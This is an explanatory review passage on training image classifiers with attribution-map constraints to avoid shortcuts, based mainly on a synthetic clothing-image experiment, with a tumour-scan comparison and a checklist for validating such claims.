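### Four objectives tested on pictures of clothing

Dembinsky and colleagues adapted these four objectives to image classification and measured their effects on model behaviour and attribution maps separately. Each image shows one of ten kinds of garment, randomly resized, rotated and placed on a small photograph. They used 20,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for each of two test sets, one matched and one with random shortcuts.

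The shortcut was a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background or a colour cast. It matched the garment category in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In another version, the shortcut was assigned at random and matched in 10% of images, as expected by chance with ten categories. A further version had no shortcut. The team trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

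| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classify the garment on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Give every category the same probability when the garment is hidden |
| Invariance | Reduce the share of attribution outside the garment |
| Alignment | Make the map resemble the garment's mask |

Invariance is closely related to the Energy loss. If a map has four cells with values 4, 1, 2 and 1, and the first two cells are on the garment, the Invariance penalty is 3/8, which is 1 minus the EPG score. Alignment is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the mask. It is 0.25 for this map and would be zero for a map spread evenly over the garment, so, like the L1 loss, it rewards a map that fills the whole object.

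Training on the garment alone worked best. It raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the objectives that constrain the map. The gains were clearest for squares and for backgrounds that matched the garment in 95% of training images. With weak shortcuts there was little to correct, and without a shortcut no objective helped noticeably. Accuracy often fell on images where the shortcut matched the garment, as expected when a network stops using a cue that still works there.

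Colour casts were harder to correct. Removing the background leaves the cast on the garment, so the edited image still contains the shortcut. The two map objectives did relatively better on these images, but their gains were small and inconsistent.

The ranking was different for the maps. Invariance and alignment raised attribution on the garment by up to 14 points, while sufficiency raised it less. The improvement was similar for input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but weaker for LIME and two other methods that hide parts of the image. The team had used input gradients in training, so the methods most similar to input gradients improved most.

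The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all four were combined. The combination did well on some of the corner squares but often lowered matched accuracy considerably. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the combination was the best method, and matching the map to the annotation was the most useful single objective. The results may differ because one study used object descriptions and the other used pixels, but neither study tested this.

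### Foreground-only and shortcut-only tests

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images that contained only one kind of evidence, because accuracy on images with random shortcuts does not measure which evidence a network used.

The foreground-only test keeps the garment in its position and fills everything else with the dataset's average colour. The shortcut-only test removes the garment and leaves only the coloured square on the average colour, the photographic background with the garment's area filled in, or the colour cast. The shortcut always matches the label in this test, so a network that relies on it completely could score 100%, while one that ignores it would score about 10%.

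The *foreground preference* is a network's accuracy on garments alone minus its accuracy on shortcuts alone. If a network scores 60% on garments and 90% on shortcuts, its preference is −30 points. If guidance changes these scores to 70% and 40%, the preference becomes +30 points. Interpreting the preference requires both accuracies, because a network that scores 30% and 10% has a preference of +20 points but is bad at recognising clothes.

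Before guidance, the ResNet-18 relied mainly on the corner square, even when the square matched the garment in only half of the training images. With backgrounds and colour casts, it relied mainly on the garment when the shortcut was weak and more on the shortcut as it grew stronger. The sufficiency objective shifted reliance to the garment most consistently, for squares and strong background shortcuts. The uncertainty objective sometimes lowered shortcut-only accuracy but often lowered foreground-only accuracy too.

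The foreground-only test somewhat favours the sufficiency objective, which trains the network on the same kind of image. Part of the gain on this test could come from familiarity with plain backgrounds, but that would not explain the objective's better accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts.

These tests also cannot replace a shifted test set. Ying and colleagues measured similar properties on matched images, including accuracy when the network received only the relevant parts. Across their networks, this accuracy correlated at 0.33 with accuracy on shifted images, compared with 0.86 for ordinary matched accuracy. Adding all their right-reason measures to matched accuracy did not improve the prediction (0.85).

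### Faithfulness followed neither accuracy nor plausibility

For their fourth measure, Dembinsky and colleagues altered each image a few pixels at a time and checked whether the network still gave its original answer. They altered the pixels once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in the opposite order. If the map is faithful, the answer should change early in the first case and late in the second. The score is

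$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(b_k - a_k), \qquad w_k = \left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\right)^3$$

where *a*ₖ is 1 if the answer is unchanged after *k* of the *n* steps with the highest-scoring pixels first, and 0 otherwise. *b*ₖ is the same with the lowest-scoring pixels first. The weight *w*ₖ is largest for the early steps. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.125 and 0.016. A map whose highest-scoring pixels change the answer at once, and whose lowest-scoring pixels change it only at the last step, scores 1 + 0.42 + 0.125 ≈ 1.55.

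Guidance had no consistent effect on this score. Invariance and alignment sometimes improved it, mainly for gradient-based maps of the ResNet-18. When backgrounds matched the garment in 95% of training images, sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference but made the maps from all six attribution methods less faithful.

The combined objective gave an even clearer example with the strongest corner square. Accuracy on random shortcuts rose and the network relied more on the garment. Much more of the attribution also fell on the garment, but faithfulness dropped. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the map towards the garment more than it had increased the network's reliance on it. Before guidance, a map that highlighted the square was implausible but described the network well.

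A similar split appears in brain scans. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour. They added a loss that makes Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped, without using tumour masks. The share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%, and the share of maps whose highest point lay inside it rose from 27.2% to 36.0%.

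Three faithfulness tests gave mixed results on whether the maps had improved. Restoring the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image recovered the network's confidence faster than before (0.73 to 0.78, higher is better). Deleting them from the full image reduced its confidence more slowly (0.36 to 0.41, lower is better). A test that removed whole regions gave 0.57 both times. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so these small differences may be due to chance. Overall, the tests gave no sign that faithfulness improved as localisation did.

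Akter and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this collection can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. Both their networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, with less than 6% of the attribution inside the tumour.

### Limits of the clothing experiment

The images are synthetic and the researchers knew every shortcut. This made the separate tests possible but leaves natural shortcuts untested. They also used only input gradients as the map in training. Using Grad-CAM or B-cos instead might connect the map more closely to the network's behaviour. In the Waterbirds-100 experiments by Rao and colleagues, moving the marked region from the bird to the background changed B-cos networks' predictions in the intended direction.

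The penalties may also have been too weak. The team tried five values of λ, from 0.05 to 1. Ross and colleagues had recommended making the penalty about as large as the classification loss, but the invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than that, especially for the transformer. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that small values of λ already changed the maps and that larger ones changed them little further, but a stronger penalty might still have changed the network's behaviour.

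The way the team chose λ probably made the gains look larger than a developer could expect. According to the main text, the team chose the value with the highest accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts, although an appendix mentions the validation set. Picking the best of five results on the test set can produce a small gain by chance, which matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8. The team also chose the weights of the combined objective one at a time, so a joint search might have improved its results.

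### Checks for a claim that a model is right for the right reasons

An attribution map on the object is compatible with a network that still uses the shortcut. On X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive link between overlap and accuracy under a shift. A study therefore needs other evidence before it can claim that guidance corrected the model:

1. **Test on shifted images that played no part in training or in choosing the settings.** Report matched accuracy as well, and use more than one kind of shift if possible, since a network may have replaced one shortcut with another. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, a network trained to ignore coloured patches on skin photographs had maps that highlighted the dark corners of the images.
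2. **Change the evidence directly.** Add the suspected cue to images from other categories and count how many predictions switch, as Adebayo and colleagues did in 2022. The foreground-only and shortcut-only tests provide further evidence, but the edited images should differ from those used in training.
3. **Repeat the training with random or inverted annotations.** In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, CDEP improved accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 18.2 points with correct marks and by 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so the marks can explain very little of the gain. For the squared-gradient penalty, the figures were 19.9 and 3.3.
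4. **Compare the method with training on the object alone.** If the simpler method works as well with the same masks, the gain is no argument for constraining the map.
5. **Compute maps with a method that training did not use, and test their faithfulness separately.** The study should report several faithfulness tests, including any that disagree, because each depends on how the researchers alter the image.
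6. **Train each network several times and report the variation.** Differences of one or two points from a single run can easily be due to chance.
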